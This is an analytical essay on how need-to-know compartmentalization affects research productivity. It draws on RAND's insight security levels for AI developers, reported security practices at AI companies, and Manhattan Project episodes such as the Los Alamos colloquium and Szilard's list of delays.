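# The productivity costs of need-to-know compartmentalization in research organizations

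## What compartmentalization restricts and how its cost is counted

Compartmentalization divides an organization's knowledge into parts and lets each member see only the parts their own task requires. Armies and intelligence services use it, and during the Second World War the US government applied it to science on a large scale in the Manhattan Project, the program that built the first atomic bombs. It limits what a spy, a defector or a careless talker can give away, but it also limits the knowledge colleagues can draw on, and research depends heavily on people using what others have found.

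Companies that develop the most capable AI systems now face the question of how large that cost is. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a report from the policy research organization RAND, makes compartmentalization the central principle for protecting such a company's know-how. How much this would slow the company down is still mostly guesswork. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists as open questions the cost of protecting algorithmic secrets and how much the rules for secure facilities slow government projects. *AI Integrity* (2026), which deals with sabotage of AI systems, mentions in a footnote that lower productivity is a drawback of compartmentalization but gives no figure.

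### Clearances, compartments and a group of twelve

Most of the vocabulary comes from the US government. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in December 2009, a person may see classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need to know the information. The finding of eligibility is roughly what people call a clearance. Need-to-know is judged separately for each person and piece of information, so thousands of people can hold the same clearance without any of them having the right to open a given file. Outside government, "need-to-know" means that people receive only the information their own task requires.

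A compartment is a defined body of information with its own list of people allowed to see it. A person is "read in" when formally admitted to a compartment, usually through a briefing and a further signature. The strictest official version is the special access program, a classified program with tighter access limits than its classification level alone requires. Only a handful of senior officials may create one. Unless a statute requires the program, they must first find that the threat to the information, or its vulnerability, is exceptional and that the ordinary criteria for access will not protect it. The order also requires them to keep the number of such programs to an "absolute minimum" and to review each one every year. It directs agencies to make classified information as accessible as possible to people who meet the three conditions. The drafters seem to have considered tight compartments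 burdensome enough to limit.

For example, suppose a company has twelve people working on a battery that holds its charge in cold weather. Four mix electrolytes (the liquid that carries charge inside the cell), four make electrodes and four test the finished cells. All twelve share a drive and meet every Monday. At one meeting a tester shows a curve that drops sharply at minus ten degrees. An electrode maker remembers seeing that shape when a coating cracked, and by Tuesday someone is examining the coating under a microscope.

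Then the company learns that a competitor has been approaching its staff, and it splits the group into three compartments. The testers now get cells with batch numbers but no recipes, and they report back only that batch 14 failed. This report is a mediated transfer, a reduced summary that passes between compartments in place of the original material. The curve stays with the testers. An electrode maker who wants it can file a request, which the head of testing might decide in a day or a week, but the electrode maker first has to suspect that there is a curve worth asking for. Nobody in the group has become less trustworthy, and in a government laboratory all twelve might hold the same clearance.

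### Secrecy toward outsiders and compartments inside

The company in the example was already keeping its battery secret from outsiders. This external secrecy is a separate choice from compartmentalization, which restricts what people inside the organization share with each other. University laboratories usually have neither. Many firms guard their trade secrets closely but let almost any engineer read almost any internal document. Weapons programs tend to have both, which is one reason accounts of them often fail to separate the two costs.

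Quist's *Security Classification of Information* is a guide written mainly for people who classify documents in the US Department of Energy. Most of the harms described in its chapter on science come from external secrecy. Scientists elsewhere repeat work already done, the world's experts never get to check the results, and good researchers decline jobs that will not let them publish. One passage concerns restrictions within an organization. In open fields, news often enters a laboratory through a "technological gatekeeper", a colleague who keeps up with work elsewhere and passes it on. Quist notes that no such figure is apparent in classified fields and suggests need-to-know as a possible reason, because it can stop a scientist from discussing a problem with a gatekeeper in another group of the same organization, even when both have equal clearances.

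Most of the measured evidence concerns external secrecy, including economists' studies of patents that the government ordered inventors to keep secret. The question for AI companies is mainly about compartments, since the leading ones already withhold much of their best work from the public. The estimates for external secrecy do not carry over directly, and it is hard to say whether they would overstate or understate the productivity lost to compartments. External secrecy cuts off a very large number of strangers, each of whom was unlikely to use the result. A compartment cuts off a few dozen people who work on neighbouring problems and were the most likely to use it, so losing each of them probably does more harm. But a manager who sees both sides can restore a colleague's access, whereas an outsider does not know whom to ask.

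### Where research loses time and where it may gain

Compartments can slow research in several ways:

- Researchers wait while somebody decides on their requests for access.
- Teams in different compartments solve the same problem twice.
- An idea in one compartment never meets the problem in another that it would have solved, as with the cracked coating.
- Fewer competent people check each result, so errors last longer and teams go further down dead ends.
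- People who do not know what their work is for cannot suggest a better way of doing it or notice that it is dangerous.
- Knowledge from one secret program does not reach another program that needs it.
- Scientists lose the respect of a wide circle of peers, which is much of what motivates them, and some never take the job.
- Managers make decisions without facts that somebody down the corridor already has.
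- Guards, vetting, secure rooms and document inventories take money that could have paid for research.

There are possible gains as well:

- A team with no view of its neighbours' problems may concentrate on its own, as General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, believed.
- A small closed team has fewer visitors and fewer reviewers, and may decide faster.
- Managers may approve risky or sensitive work that they would never start if the whole staff could see it.
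- Rivals get the results later, which raises the value of the research to its owner even if it does nothing for the speed.

The same restriction can both help and hurt productivity. A small team can move quickly without an outside reviewer, but that reviewer would have caught its mistake.

### What to count

Whether these effects add up to a loss depends partly on what productivity means, and people who argue about secrecy often mean different things by it. Some mean the time to a fixed result, measured in the months it takes to get a particular bomb, aircraft or AI model working as specified. Others mean output per researcher, measured in results, designs or patents per person or per hour worked. Productivity can also include follow-on invention, the later work that builds on an earlier discovery.

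The same policy can improve one of these measures and worsen another. Suppose the split battery group, without its Monday meetings, delivers two months early, but nobody ever finds out why the coating cracked. Time to a fixed result has improved, while follow-on invention has suffered because the next battery starts with the same fault. An organization with a single urgent goal may reasonably accept that tradeoff, but a company that expects to build a new generation of its product every year should be more reluctant.

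Effective research labor, which is researchers' working time minus what restrictions waste, is narrower than any of the three and easier to estimate. If each of the twelve loses four hours of a forty-hour week to requests and waiting, the group has the labor of 10.8 people. This figure leaves out the conversation that never took place, because it used no working hours. It also does not convert directly into calendar time. A week in which the testers sit idle delays the battery by a week if everyone else is waiting for them, but hardly at all if there is other work to do.

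These costs are harder to measure in secret work, most obviously because there is no control group. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, the physicist Leo Szilard testified to Congress after the war that the project could have had its result eighteen months earlier without compartments. Groves gave no figure, but maintained that his rule of telling people only what their jobs required had "greatly improved overall efficiency". Each man had reasons to see the project as he did. No version of it was run without compartments, so Szilard's figure is a critic's informed guess.

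Sealed records make output per researcher particularly hard to measure. Quist quotes a manager at one of the Department of Energy's weapons laboratories who saw "far more progress" in unclassified fields than in classified ones. He may have been right, but progress is also far easier to see in unclassified fields, and a count of published papers would favour openness even if secrecy did not slow research. Governments can count the cost of administering secrets. Quist puts it at about $5.2 billion for the US government and its contractors in fiscal year 2000, and gives a figure from the early 1970s of 36 cents for each annual inventory of a Top Secret document. These figures cover security spending but leave out researchers' lost time, so a total based on them alone understates the cost of secrecy.

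Selection also biases comparisons between secret and open projects. Governments and firms keep their most important projects secret and give them the best people, the most money and priority for supplies. A secret project that finishes quickly may have done so because of its budget and despite its compartments. The bias can also run the other way, since important projects are often harder than the open work they are compared with. Studies of patents under secrecy orders provide better evidence than most, because patents are dated and later patents cite them. The best figures therefore concern follow-on invention and external secrecy, while the evidence on compartments is largely testimony.

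### Assume breach

Organizations used to defend their computers mainly by keeping intruders out and trusting whoever was inside. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which advises on the security of government networks, recommends a different approach. Its *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021) treats a breach as inevitable or as something that has probably already happened. NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) gives the current definition of "assume breach" as operating as though an adversary is already present, planning to deny access by default, and logging and inspecting everything for suspicious activity. An organization can plan this way without any evidence of an actual intruder.

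Compartments let a defender who expects some accounts to be compromised limit how much each account can reach. If an intruder takes over a researcher's laptop on a conventional network, they can use that person's credentials to map the system, gain further privileges and move from machine to machine, collecting what they find. On a segmented network with minimal permissions, the intruder gets roughly what that one researcher could see.

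The battery group shows how much protection this gives. Suppose a thief has an even chance of getting into each of the three teams within a year, independently of the others. If everyone can see everything, one success is enough, and the chance of losing the whole design is seven in eight. After the split, the thief needs to get into all three teams, and the chance drops to one in eight. The expected share of the design that leaks falls much less, from 87.5 percent to 50 percent. Compartments therefore protect a secret best when its value lies in the combination of its parts, and less when small pieces are valuable on their own. Real break-ins are not independent, because a method that works on one team often works on the next.

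This matters for AI because much of what a developer would like to protect comes in small pieces. An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. A model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, are large files that a company can keep on a few guarded servers. Insights exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some of the most important could leak through an overheard phone call. NSA's guidance covers accounts, devices and data, but for insights the same logic extends to people and conversations. The RAND framework, which has five security levels for insights, therefore reduces both the number of places where insights are kept and the number of people who know the whole. The RAND researchers expect the conflict between security and productivity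 at the higher levels to be sharper for insights than for weights.

Nobody can take back knowledge that has leaked. If a company presumes that an intruder has already copied some of its secrets, new restrictions do nothing for those. They can only protect what the intruder does not have yet: later models, training methods that are still in development, and plans for research. That is often still worth a good deal. A stolen model is useful as it stands, whereas a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, if the thief has the computers and engineers to apply it. New methods also make old ones obsolete. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a thief who stopped at today's methods would need twice the company's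 computing power after eight months and eight times as much after two years. (The true gap would be smaller, since published advances reach the thief too.)

By the same arithmetic, if compartments slowed the company's own progress by a fifth, so that each halving took ten months, its advantage after two years would be a little over five times instead of eight. The restrictions also have no natural end date, because an organization that assumes a breach never declares the intruder gone. The NSA warned in its 2021 guidance that administrators may tire of denying access by default, and that the benefits shrink or vanish if they stop applying the policy consistently.

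## Time lost to access requests at an AI developer

When an organization denies access by default, its researchers have to ask for much of what they need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues follow one such request through an invented AI company, FrontierOrg. The company's training team has developed a recipe of techniques and settings that brings a model to a given capability with substantially less computing power than competitors use. Dr. Chen works on a different team that selects the training data. Her team is deciding which data to prioritize next, and she needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data mix.

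The RAND researchers work through the same request with no controls and then at each of their five insight security levels (ISLs). Each level includes the controls of the levels below it and should stop an attacker of a certain strength, measured in people, time and money. The framework does not specify which level a company should choose.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Who acts on the request | What Chen receives |
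|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | None in particular | One colleague | The full recipe, in a chat channel that dozens of employees can read |
| ISL1 | An amateur with several days and $1,000 | Nobody, since she can open the training team's files herself | The full recipe |
| ISL2 | One professional with several weeks and $10,000 | Her manager and the head of the training team | A summary of how efficiency varies with the data |
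| ISL3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | The owner of the training compartment and a researcher who writes the summary | A sanitized summary, sent through a logged channel |
| ISL4 | A hundred specialists with a year, $10 million and a state's resources | Two approvers, plus the people who jointly control the transfer | A sanitized summary with a hidden marker unique to her copy |
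| ISL5 | A thousand specialists with several years and $1 billion | An administrator, two researchers, a security officer and the people who hand over the storage device | A sanitized summary on removable media, at a fixed handoff point |

### How the answer changes with the level

Chen's largest loss comes at ISL2. Up to ISL1 she gets the recipe itself, but from ISL2 onwards she gets a summary. The summary has much the same content at ISL5 as at ISL2, but more people have to act on her request and the answer comes with more restrictions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count ISL2 among the levels with a minimal operational burden. That is fair for the security team, because the practice relies on managers' judgment and needs little new software. It is less obviously true for Chen, who now has two managers between her and a document she could read at ISL1.

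The summary covers only the question she thought to ask. If she learns from it that the recipe works less well once computer code makes up more than a third of the data, she may then wonder whether mathematical text has the same effect. She could check in a few minutes if she had the recipe and the analysis behind it, but with only a summary she has to ask again. The summary may also omit a detail that only a data specialist would have noticed, as the battery testers' report omitted the curve.

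The arrangement becomes formal at ISL3. Each compartment has a codeword (ALPINE for the training team, SUMMIT for Chen's), and its members sign nondisclosure agreements specific to it. The answer to Chen's request now arrives by mediated transfer, and the monitoring system raises an alert because ALPINE has never sent anything to SUMMIT before. At ISL4, software in the core of the operating system tags every document Chen writes that draws on the summary, and the tag applies the original's export limits. If she uses the finding in a planning document, she may need a logged exemption to save that document somewhere new, so one request can lead to others.

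At ISL5 she does not know who works in ALPINE, so she cannot ask a friend there how to phrase the question. The administrators who receive her request are cleared to see its metadata but not its technical content, so they cannot help her phrase it either.

### Other rules that affect the working day

Some measures at the higher levels take up staff time even on days when nobody files a request. At ISL3, employees may use only company-managed devices for AI research, and the company limits copying and screenshots. Administrators receive elevated rights for a stated task and lose them when the allotted time runs out. At ISL4, staff must leave personal phones outside the secure areas, the buildings have no Wi-Fi, and staff can connect remotely only from a few approved locations. At ISL5, staff cannot work on insights remotely, and some might have to live on site.

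ISL4 also forbids nonlocal AI code assistants, meaning programs that write or edit code and run on an outside vendor's computers. A company that builds its own models can still run an assistant on its own machines, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that an internal assistant with access to the whole codebase might reveal one compartment's material to a user from another. The company could prevent this by giving each compartment an assistant that sees only what its members may see. Such an assistant could still write ordinary code, but it could not answer a question like Chen's, which requires material from both compartments.

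The ISL5 rule against belonging to two of the most sensitive compartments may disrupt research more than any other measure. Anyone who moves between these compartments goes through a formal review and sometimes a cooling-off period. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the rule particularly challenging for AI research, where people often need to combine insights from several areas. It also removes the easiest remedy for slow requests. At ISL3 or ISL4, FrontierOrg could give one experienced researcher access to both ALPINE and SUMMIT, and that person could answer many of Chen's questions in conversation inside SUMMIT, subject to the handling rules. At ISL5, nobody could have access to both if they were top compartments.

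### What the RAND study measured

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL3 to impose noticeable constraints and ISL4 and ISL5 to reshape how an organization operates. They give no waiting time for any version of Chen's request, and they don't quantify lost productivity in either the scenario or their chapter on the five levels.

The study's design explains the gap. Its main source was a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 with twenty experts, ten in the room and ten participating asynchronously. Before the workshop, participants used worksheets to rate how feasible each kind of attack was and how well defenses would work. The study team compared the two sets of ratings to find levels that were too weak or too strong, but none of the ratings covered researchers' lost time. The team also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. Of the twenty participants, eight worked in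 security engineering or security leadership, three knew human intelligence operations, three knew hardware security, and only one had expertise in AI research. Such a group can judge how a thief would get the recipe much better than it can judge how long Chen would wait for a summary or how much harm the wait would do.

The experts disagreed strongly about measures they expected to harm productivity, collaboration and organizational culture. They mostly disputed whether the security benefits justify the harm in a particular organization. Those who wanted strong security generally accepted that the harm was large, and those who stressed the harm generally accepted that the security was needed. Both sides assumed that the harm was large, so their agreement is not a finding. Security professionals have seen strict regimes at work, so their assumption deserves some weight, but a company cannot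 use it to predict whether it will lose 5 percent or 40 percent of its productivity.

### A rough calculation

A first estimate of the time lost to waiting needs three inputs:

share of time lost = requests per week × share of requests that block work × days waited ÷ 5

Suppose a researcher files one access request a week, and half of her requests leave her with nothing useful to do until the answer comes. If answers take half a day, she loses an average of a quarter of a day per five-day week, or 5 percent of her time. If they take two days, she loses an average of one day a week, or 20 percent. These inputs are illustrative and don't come from measurements at an AI company.

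The gap between 5 and 20 percent comes entirely from how quickly people answer requests. A company could keep the same compartments and close most of that gap by having someone on duty to handle requests. Closing it is harder at the higher levels, where more people have to act. If each person in the chain independently has an 80 percent chance of acting the same day, then 80 percent of requests clear that day with one approver, 64 percent with the two approvers of ISL4, and about 33 percent with five people in a row, which is roughly the ISL5 chain. ISL5 also has a physical handoff, which sets a minimum wait that extra staff cannot remove.

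The formula overstates the loss when waits are long. With two requests a week, half of them blocking, and a five-day wait, it puts Chen's loss at 100 percent. Because a researcher who is stuck does not file new requests, counting requests per week of actual work is more accurate. If each week of work brings *x* weeks of waiting, the share of time lost is *x* ÷ (1 + *x*). This lowers the 100 percent loss to 50 percent and the earlier 20 percent to about 17. The simple version is good enough for small losses.

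The share of requests that block work is the input people are most likely to get wrong, because it depends on what else there is to do. Researchers usually have a second experiment to run or a result to write up. Suppose Chen has one blocking request every two weeks and waits two days for access, which is 20 percent of her working time. If her fallback task is worth 70 percent as much to the company as the one she has put aside, she loses 30 percent of that 20 percent, or 6 percent of her productivity. If she also needs an hour to get back into the original task after each interruption, that adds about 1 percent, for a total of roughly 7 percent.

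Switching works best early in a project, when several lines of work are open and none is urgent. It works badly in the last weeks before a large training run, when the whole data team may depend on the same answer. Compartments themselves also make it harder, since a researcher who may see only one body of material has fewer other tasks to turn to. (For an AI agent that works through nights and weekends, the same two-day wait would take up a larger amount of working time.)

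Chen may also guess instead of waiting for an answer, in which case the formula gives no loss, even if the company spends the next two months collecting the wrong data. She may also ask less often. If a two-day wait leads her to file half as many requests, the calculated loss falls from 20 percent to 10, although she knows less than before. A company that relied on its request logs would find the least lost time in the teams that had given up asking, so it would help to ask researchers which questions they no longer send.

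The calculation also leaves out the time spent answering requests. Suppose twenty researchers outside ALPINE each send it one question a week, and each answer is a sanitized summary that takes two hours to write. Writing them takes forty hours a week from the people who know the recipe best, which is an eighth of the team's working time if ALPINE has eight members. At ISL5, two researchers prepare each summary together, so the share rises to a quarter. They can't recover these hours by switching tasks, because they are working rather than waiting. The team can save time by writing one summary for many readers, but a thief would look first for a standing summary that many people read.

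### What AI companies do now

The best-known case of compartments at an AI company is OpenAI. In July 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing several people close to the company, reported that OpenAI had tightened its internal controls. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft by Chinese* (2025) summarizes that report and describes "tenting", in which each project has its own compartment. OpenAI applied tenting to o1, a model it released in 2024, and restricted the sharing of code and data, and even conversations, between teams. It also introduced fingerprint scans for sensitive laboratories, isolated some systems from outside networks and blocked internet connections by default. Another summary, OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, traces the effort back to 2024 and adds that OpenAI accelerated it after the Chinese company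 DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. Both summaries rely on the same newspaper article, so they count as a single account.

One person told the newspaper that "you either had everything or nothing". The person said this eased over time, with more people getting access to the particular things they needed. The early version of tenting would produce few access requests, because people inside the tent had no need to ask and people outside had little chance of approval. It would instead cause duplicated work and missed ideas, which the formula does not count. The later version gives more people the access they need, but somebody has to make each access decision. SiliconANGLE also writes that the controls made collaboration between teams harder and slowed development, but it gives no figure or named source.

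These measures come from several RAND levels. Lists of people with access to sensitive research belong to ISL2 and ISL3, while biometric checks and isolated production networks appear at ISL4. The levels are cumulative, so a few ISL4 controls do not put a company at ISL4, and a researcher at such a company might still get most answers the way Chen does at ISL2.

Compartments at AI companies still appear fairly loose. In *How useful is the information you get*, a 2026 post, Buck estimates how much an outsider misses. He is an AI safety researcher who works outside the companies but often talks to their employees. He writes that the companies have some compartmentalization, so employees do not learn everything, but he thinks a technical employee probably closes more than half of the information gap between someone like him and the chief executive. He also mentions that researchers occasionally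 tell him things that look like leaks of important proprietary information. His estimate is a guess, and it concerns information that matters for safety, which he thinks has seldom included details of algorithms. Companies may well guard training recipes more tightly. Even with loose compartments, a company can keep secrets from the public. By his reckoning, OpenAI did so with o1 for ten months.

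The *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets out the company's security and safety goals. The public version is redacted, partly to avoid helping attackers, but all full-time employees can read the full text. Anthropic also aims to have a central record of all critical AI development work by January 2027, which AI systems would search for suspicious behavior by staff or other AI systems. This kind of monitoring takes less of researchers' time than restricting access, because they don't have to wait for permission. But it can detect a theft only during or after it, and the central record would itself be worth stealing.

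Anthropic's plan in February 2026 included a small "mock secure research environment", according to its *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of earlier versions of the roadmap. The environment would simulate isolated networks, limited remote connections and matching physical controls to show how they affect productivity. In May Anthropic postponed the first phase from mid-May to the end of September to put the resources into more general hardening. It added that early discussions had left it skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

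Anthropic reported on October 19, 2026 that it had built a prototype. Most of the effort had gone into environments where it runs workloads to test the productivity cost, and it had set aside the physical controls to do other work. It plans to move some systems that run finished models into isolated environments soon. The update gives no figure for the cost, and a figure from these tests would mostly measure how much an isolated network slows computing jobs. To learn how long someone in Chen's position waits for a summary, Anthropic would also have to put people in separate compartments and record their requests, and the update mentions no such test.

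## Groves's rule and the Los Alamos colloquium

The waiting-time formula leaves out the loss when ideas are never combined, as with the cracked coating in the battery company. Estimating this loss requires a model of how ideas combine. The best-documented dispute over the size of such losses took place inside the Manhattan Project.

### Ideas that never meet

New ideas are often combinations of old ones. Suppose an organization has 100 ideas, and any two of them might be useful together. There are 4,950 possible pairs. If managers split the staff into five sealed groups with 20 ideas each, every group can form 190 pairs, for a total of 950, or about 19 percent of the original number. For combinations of three ideas, the share is about 3.5 percent.

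These figures greatly exaggerate the damage, because most pairs are useless and the useful ones do not fall at random. Managers put people in the same group because their work belongs together, so many useful pairs lie inside one compartment from the start. Call that share *s*. Some of the others still meet because somebody passes a summary across the boundary. Call the share that mediated transfer rescues *m*. Then:

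share of useful combinations lost = (1 − *s*) × (1 − *m*)

If *s* is 0.8 and *m* is 0.5, a fifth of the useful pairs cross a boundary and half of those survive, so the organization loses 10 percent of its useful pairs. If *s* is 0.6 and *m* is 0.25, it loses 30 percent. All four inputs are illustrative.

The value of *s* depends on how well managers can predict which ideas belong together. They can draw sensible boundaries in a plant that runs a settled process, but not in a team still looking for the process, because nobody yet knows which facts will matter. The value of *m* depends on whether people on one side of a boundary know what the other side needs. The formula treats a missed combination as lost for good, but in practice people often find it later or somewhere else, in which case it is only delayed.

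### Groves's policy

The American uranium program was compartmentalized two years before Groves joined it. In June 1940 it came under the National Defense Research Committee, a new federal body for military research, which took its security rules from the Army and Navy and required strict compartmentalization. Groves, an Army engineer, took charge in September 1942 and applied the principle to a much larger organization. In his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), he claims that it made work more efficient because people kept to their own work instead of following their curiosity into other people's.

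Groves had some reason to worry about scientists' curiosity. In the Nuclear Museum's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, recorded in January 1965, he describes touring the laboratories at Columbia, Chicago and Berkeley soon after he took over. He was horrified by how little they could give him that a builder could use, and he thought they were working at a normal scientific pace. He may well have seen a physicist's broad interest in the whole problem as a cause of delay, but his claim about efficiency is still only a manager's impression.

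Groves was willing to drop other security rules when they took too much time. He says in the interview that clearing the staff of the chemical company du Pont before talking to them would have added six months. He also cleared J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist he had chosen to run the bomb laboratory, by written order, because Oppenheimer's past contacts with Communists made an ordinary clearance impossible. These rules concerned clearance rather than need-to-know, but Groves evidently knew that security could delay the bomb, and he kept the compartments anyway.

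### How the colloquium worked

Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that designed and built the bombs. Groves first planned to put its scientists in uniform, but many of those Oppenheimer wanted to recruit refused to work in a military laboratory. According to *Scientists and Security*, part of the Department of Energy's history of the project, Oppenheimer insisted on free communication inside the laboratory and accepted tight controls on leaks to the outside in return. The Army fenced the site, censored personal mail and restricted travel. Los Alamos therefore combined very strong external secrecy with weak internal compartmentalization.

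By June 1943 Oppenheimer had settled the internal rules. Anyone could read a document if having it would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily. Group leaders could grant access to particular pieces of information, and division leaders could recommend general access for anyone with a clearance. The laboratory didn't regulate conversation but urged people to think before they spoke. Chen would have had the training recipe the same day under these rules.

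The laboratory also started a weekly colloquium. In the Nuclear Museum's *Innovation Through Teamwork*, veterans Ben Diven and Haskell Sheinberg recall that speakers from different groups described their projects and what was going wrong. Sheinberg remembers that they always ended by naming their main problems and asking who could help. Chen had to get the right question to the right team, whereas a colloquium speaker described a problem to a few hundred people at once. Someone with the answer could offer it without having known beforehand that anybody wanted it.

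Groves complained that the colloquium involved too much discussion of the project as a whole. Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale. They agreed to admit members of the scientific staff but not technicians or other non-staff. Groves still forbade discussion of production schedules and engineering details from Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where plants enriched uranium, and from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which worked on reactors. The Department of Energy calls this information vital to Los Alamos, which needed to know how much material would arrive and when. Diven remembers that people could discuss everything at the colloquium, but he is describing life at Los Alamos, and the bans concerned other sites.

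If 300 people attend such a meeting for an hour each week, it takes 300 hours of staff time, or seven and a half 40-hour working weeks. A problem that holds up four people for three months uses about 2,080 hours. By that measure, solving one such problem on the first day would save nearly as much time as seven weekly meetings take.

It is harder to know how often the colloquium helped in this way. Diven says people unconnected to a group very frequently came up with an idea that mattered to it, and the historian David Kaiser thinks the project could not have succeeded without the colloquium. Neither gives an example of a problem the colloquium solved. Both are describing a laboratory that succeeded, and people tend to credit a success to whatever they enjoyed about it.

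### Feynman's half hour in Chicago

In *Los Alamos From Below*, Richard Feynman describes a more specific case from just before Los Alamos opened. Then a graduate student, he had been working at Princeton on a method of separating uranium isotopes (forms of the element that differ in mass), which the project decided not to use. While the group waited for its new laboratory, its leader, Robert Wilson, sent him to Chicago. He was to tell each group there that he was going to work with them, listen until he understood one problem well enough to start on it, and then go to the next group. While one man was explaining his problem, Feynman asked why he did not do it a different way. The man then solved it in half an hour, after his group had worked on it for three months.

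The group had already spent three months on the problem when Feynman arrived, so his visit saved only the time it would still have needed, which nobody knows. If he had come at the beginning, he might have saved most of the three months. He does not identify the problem or mention whether other work was waiting for it. He visited every group but tells of only one such success, and he felt guilty about leaving the others without helping them. It isn't clear that compartments were to blame, since a visitor with a fresh eye can help an open group too, and the distance between Princeton and Chicago could also have limited contact. The visit depended heavily on luck, because Wilson had people to spare for it only because Los Alamos was not ready.

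### The Navy's thermal diffusion plant

The Navy's work on uranium is a better documented case of knowledge reaching the right people late. A uranium bomb needs uranium-235, which makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Liquid thermal diffusion separates this lighter isotope from the heavier one in a tall column with one hot wall and one cold wall. The physicist Philip Abelson developed the method and worked on it from 1941 for the Navy, which wanted nuclear power for submarines. President Roosevelt had made the bomb an Army program and excluded the Navy from its deliberations.

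The order kept information from moving in either direction. In January 1943 the Navy's Ross Gunn asked Vannevar Bush, who headed the government's wartime research agency, for information about reactor design. Bush refused, and Gunn did not know that a reactor had been running in Chicago since December. That autumn the Manhattan Project stopped allocating uranium hexafluoride to the Navy, although Abelson, whose columns used the compound, had invented the method of making it in quantity.

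In April 1944 Oppenheimer wrote to Groves that Abelson's work deserved a closer look. The project's two large enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Y-12 and K-25, were in serious trouble. Abelson's process could not produce uranium pure enough for a bomb, but Oppenheimer suggested that Y-12 would do better if it were fed the slightly enriched uranium the process could produce. According to the Department of Energy's *The Navy and Thermal Diffusion*, Groves did not know about the Navy's latest progress until he read this letter. He saw the value of the suggestion immediately and gave a contractor 90 days to bring a plant with 2,142 columns into operation. The builders finished in 69 days, according to the Nuclear Museum.

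The news had traveled indirectly. The Nuclear Museum reports that Abelson reached Oppenheimer through a memo to the physicist Edward Teller. In another Nuclear Museum account, Abelson recalls that he was then told to go to the balcony of the Warner Theater at eight o'clock with a one-page summary of his project. Captain William Parsons, who ran the Ordnance Division at Los Alamos, met him there. A single page, passed through an intermediary, was enough to convey the news.

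The people in charge had known about thermal diffusion for a long time, which weakens the case that the order shutting out the Navy was a costly mistake. Groves visited the Navy's pilot plant twice in late 1942. In January 1943 a group from the project's executive committee also visited, and calculated that making bomb-grade uranium by this method alone would take 21,800 columns and about $75 million, with no product before 1946. That was a sound reason to reject using it alone. One of the visitors, Eger Murphree, suggested using the process to enrich uranium partway, in place of the first stages of K-25. Fifteen months before Oppenheimer's letter, the committee considered and rejected this idea, which was close to the one officials later adopted. By the time Oppenheimer wrote, the other plants were failing and he needed their product.

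Estimates suggest the plant sped up production of the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb by about a week. If the gain grew in proportion to running time, starting early enough to double the plant's working life before Hiroshima would have saved perhaps one more week. That assumption is crude, and Y-12 could not have used much more feed before it was running properly. The Manhattan Project's most famous example of knowledge held up at a boundary therefore seems to have caused a delay of weeks rather than months. Rivalry between the services and a technical judgment also contributed to the barrier, along with secrecy.

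### Eighteen months

Leo Szilard estimated after the war that compartments had delayed the project by eighteen months. He had already set out his complaints at length in February 1944 in *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (Szilard, 1944), which lists five delays that he blamed on compartments.

| Delay | Who could not share what | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Americans did not see that a small uranium bomb was possible | Szilard and Enrico Fermi, who measured fission, and Harold Urey, who studied isotope separation | The key measurements dated from 1939, before the restrictions |
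| A cheaper way of making uranium metal arrived in mid-1942 instead of 1941 | Szilard did not know that Urey's project had the necessary compound | The uranium work had little money until the end of 1941 |
| Theoretical work on one way of setting off a bomb started late | Szilard and Teller | Teller lacked a clearance |
| Six months passed before anyone saw how important it was to purify plutonium | Szilard and Teller | The same |
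| Work on a centrifuge to separate isotopes fell behind | Engineers at Westinghouse and the managers who controlled their facilities | Szilard admitted that the scientists knew too little to be sure |

The small bomb is the most serious item on the list. At Columbia, Szilard and Fermi studied how uranium splits, while Urey worked on separating its isotopes. Their combined results showed how small a bomb made from the separated isotope could be. From the fall of 1940, security rules limited what they could tell each other, and in November new contracts barred Fermi and Szilard from information about the centrifuge. Szilard was so discouraged that he never wrote up his 1939 measurements. He was certain that without the restrictions he and Urey would have done the simple calculation of the bomb's size.

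Two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, had already done a similar calculation for a uranium bomb in March 1940. As enemy aliens they could not work on radar, which was secret, so they were free to work on uranium. The British reported their findings to the Americans in 1941. The Nuclear Museum calls the British report the proof that Bush had been waiting for. By early December an American committee had confirmed that a bomb was possible in theory.

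This supports Szilard up to a point. But the Columbia scientists had the measurement in 1939 and were free to talk until the fall of 1940, so secrecy cannot explain why nobody did the calculation in that time. If they had done it at the end of 1940 and the government had then taken the same half year to react, full funding would have started in mid-1941 instead of January 1942. It is doubtful that officials would have listened without the British, since Szilard's main complaint was that they did not listen to him.

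The two delays that involved Teller were caused by clearance problems rather than need-to-know rules. In January 1942 Szilard and Fermi were told to stop talking to Teller because he was not considered cleared. A quicker decision on his clearance would have solved this without changing any compartments.

The delays also cannot simply be added up, because several of them ran through the same months of early 1942, and a delay postponed the first bomb only if everything else was waiting for it. A late start on purifying plutonium did little harm while there was almost no plutonium to purify. The delay in uranium metal probably mattered more, because Szilard recalls that the Chicago reactor ran within two days of the arrival of pure materials. But the Army gave du Pont the contract for the production reactors at about the same time as that first run, in late 1942, so it did not wait long for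 the result.

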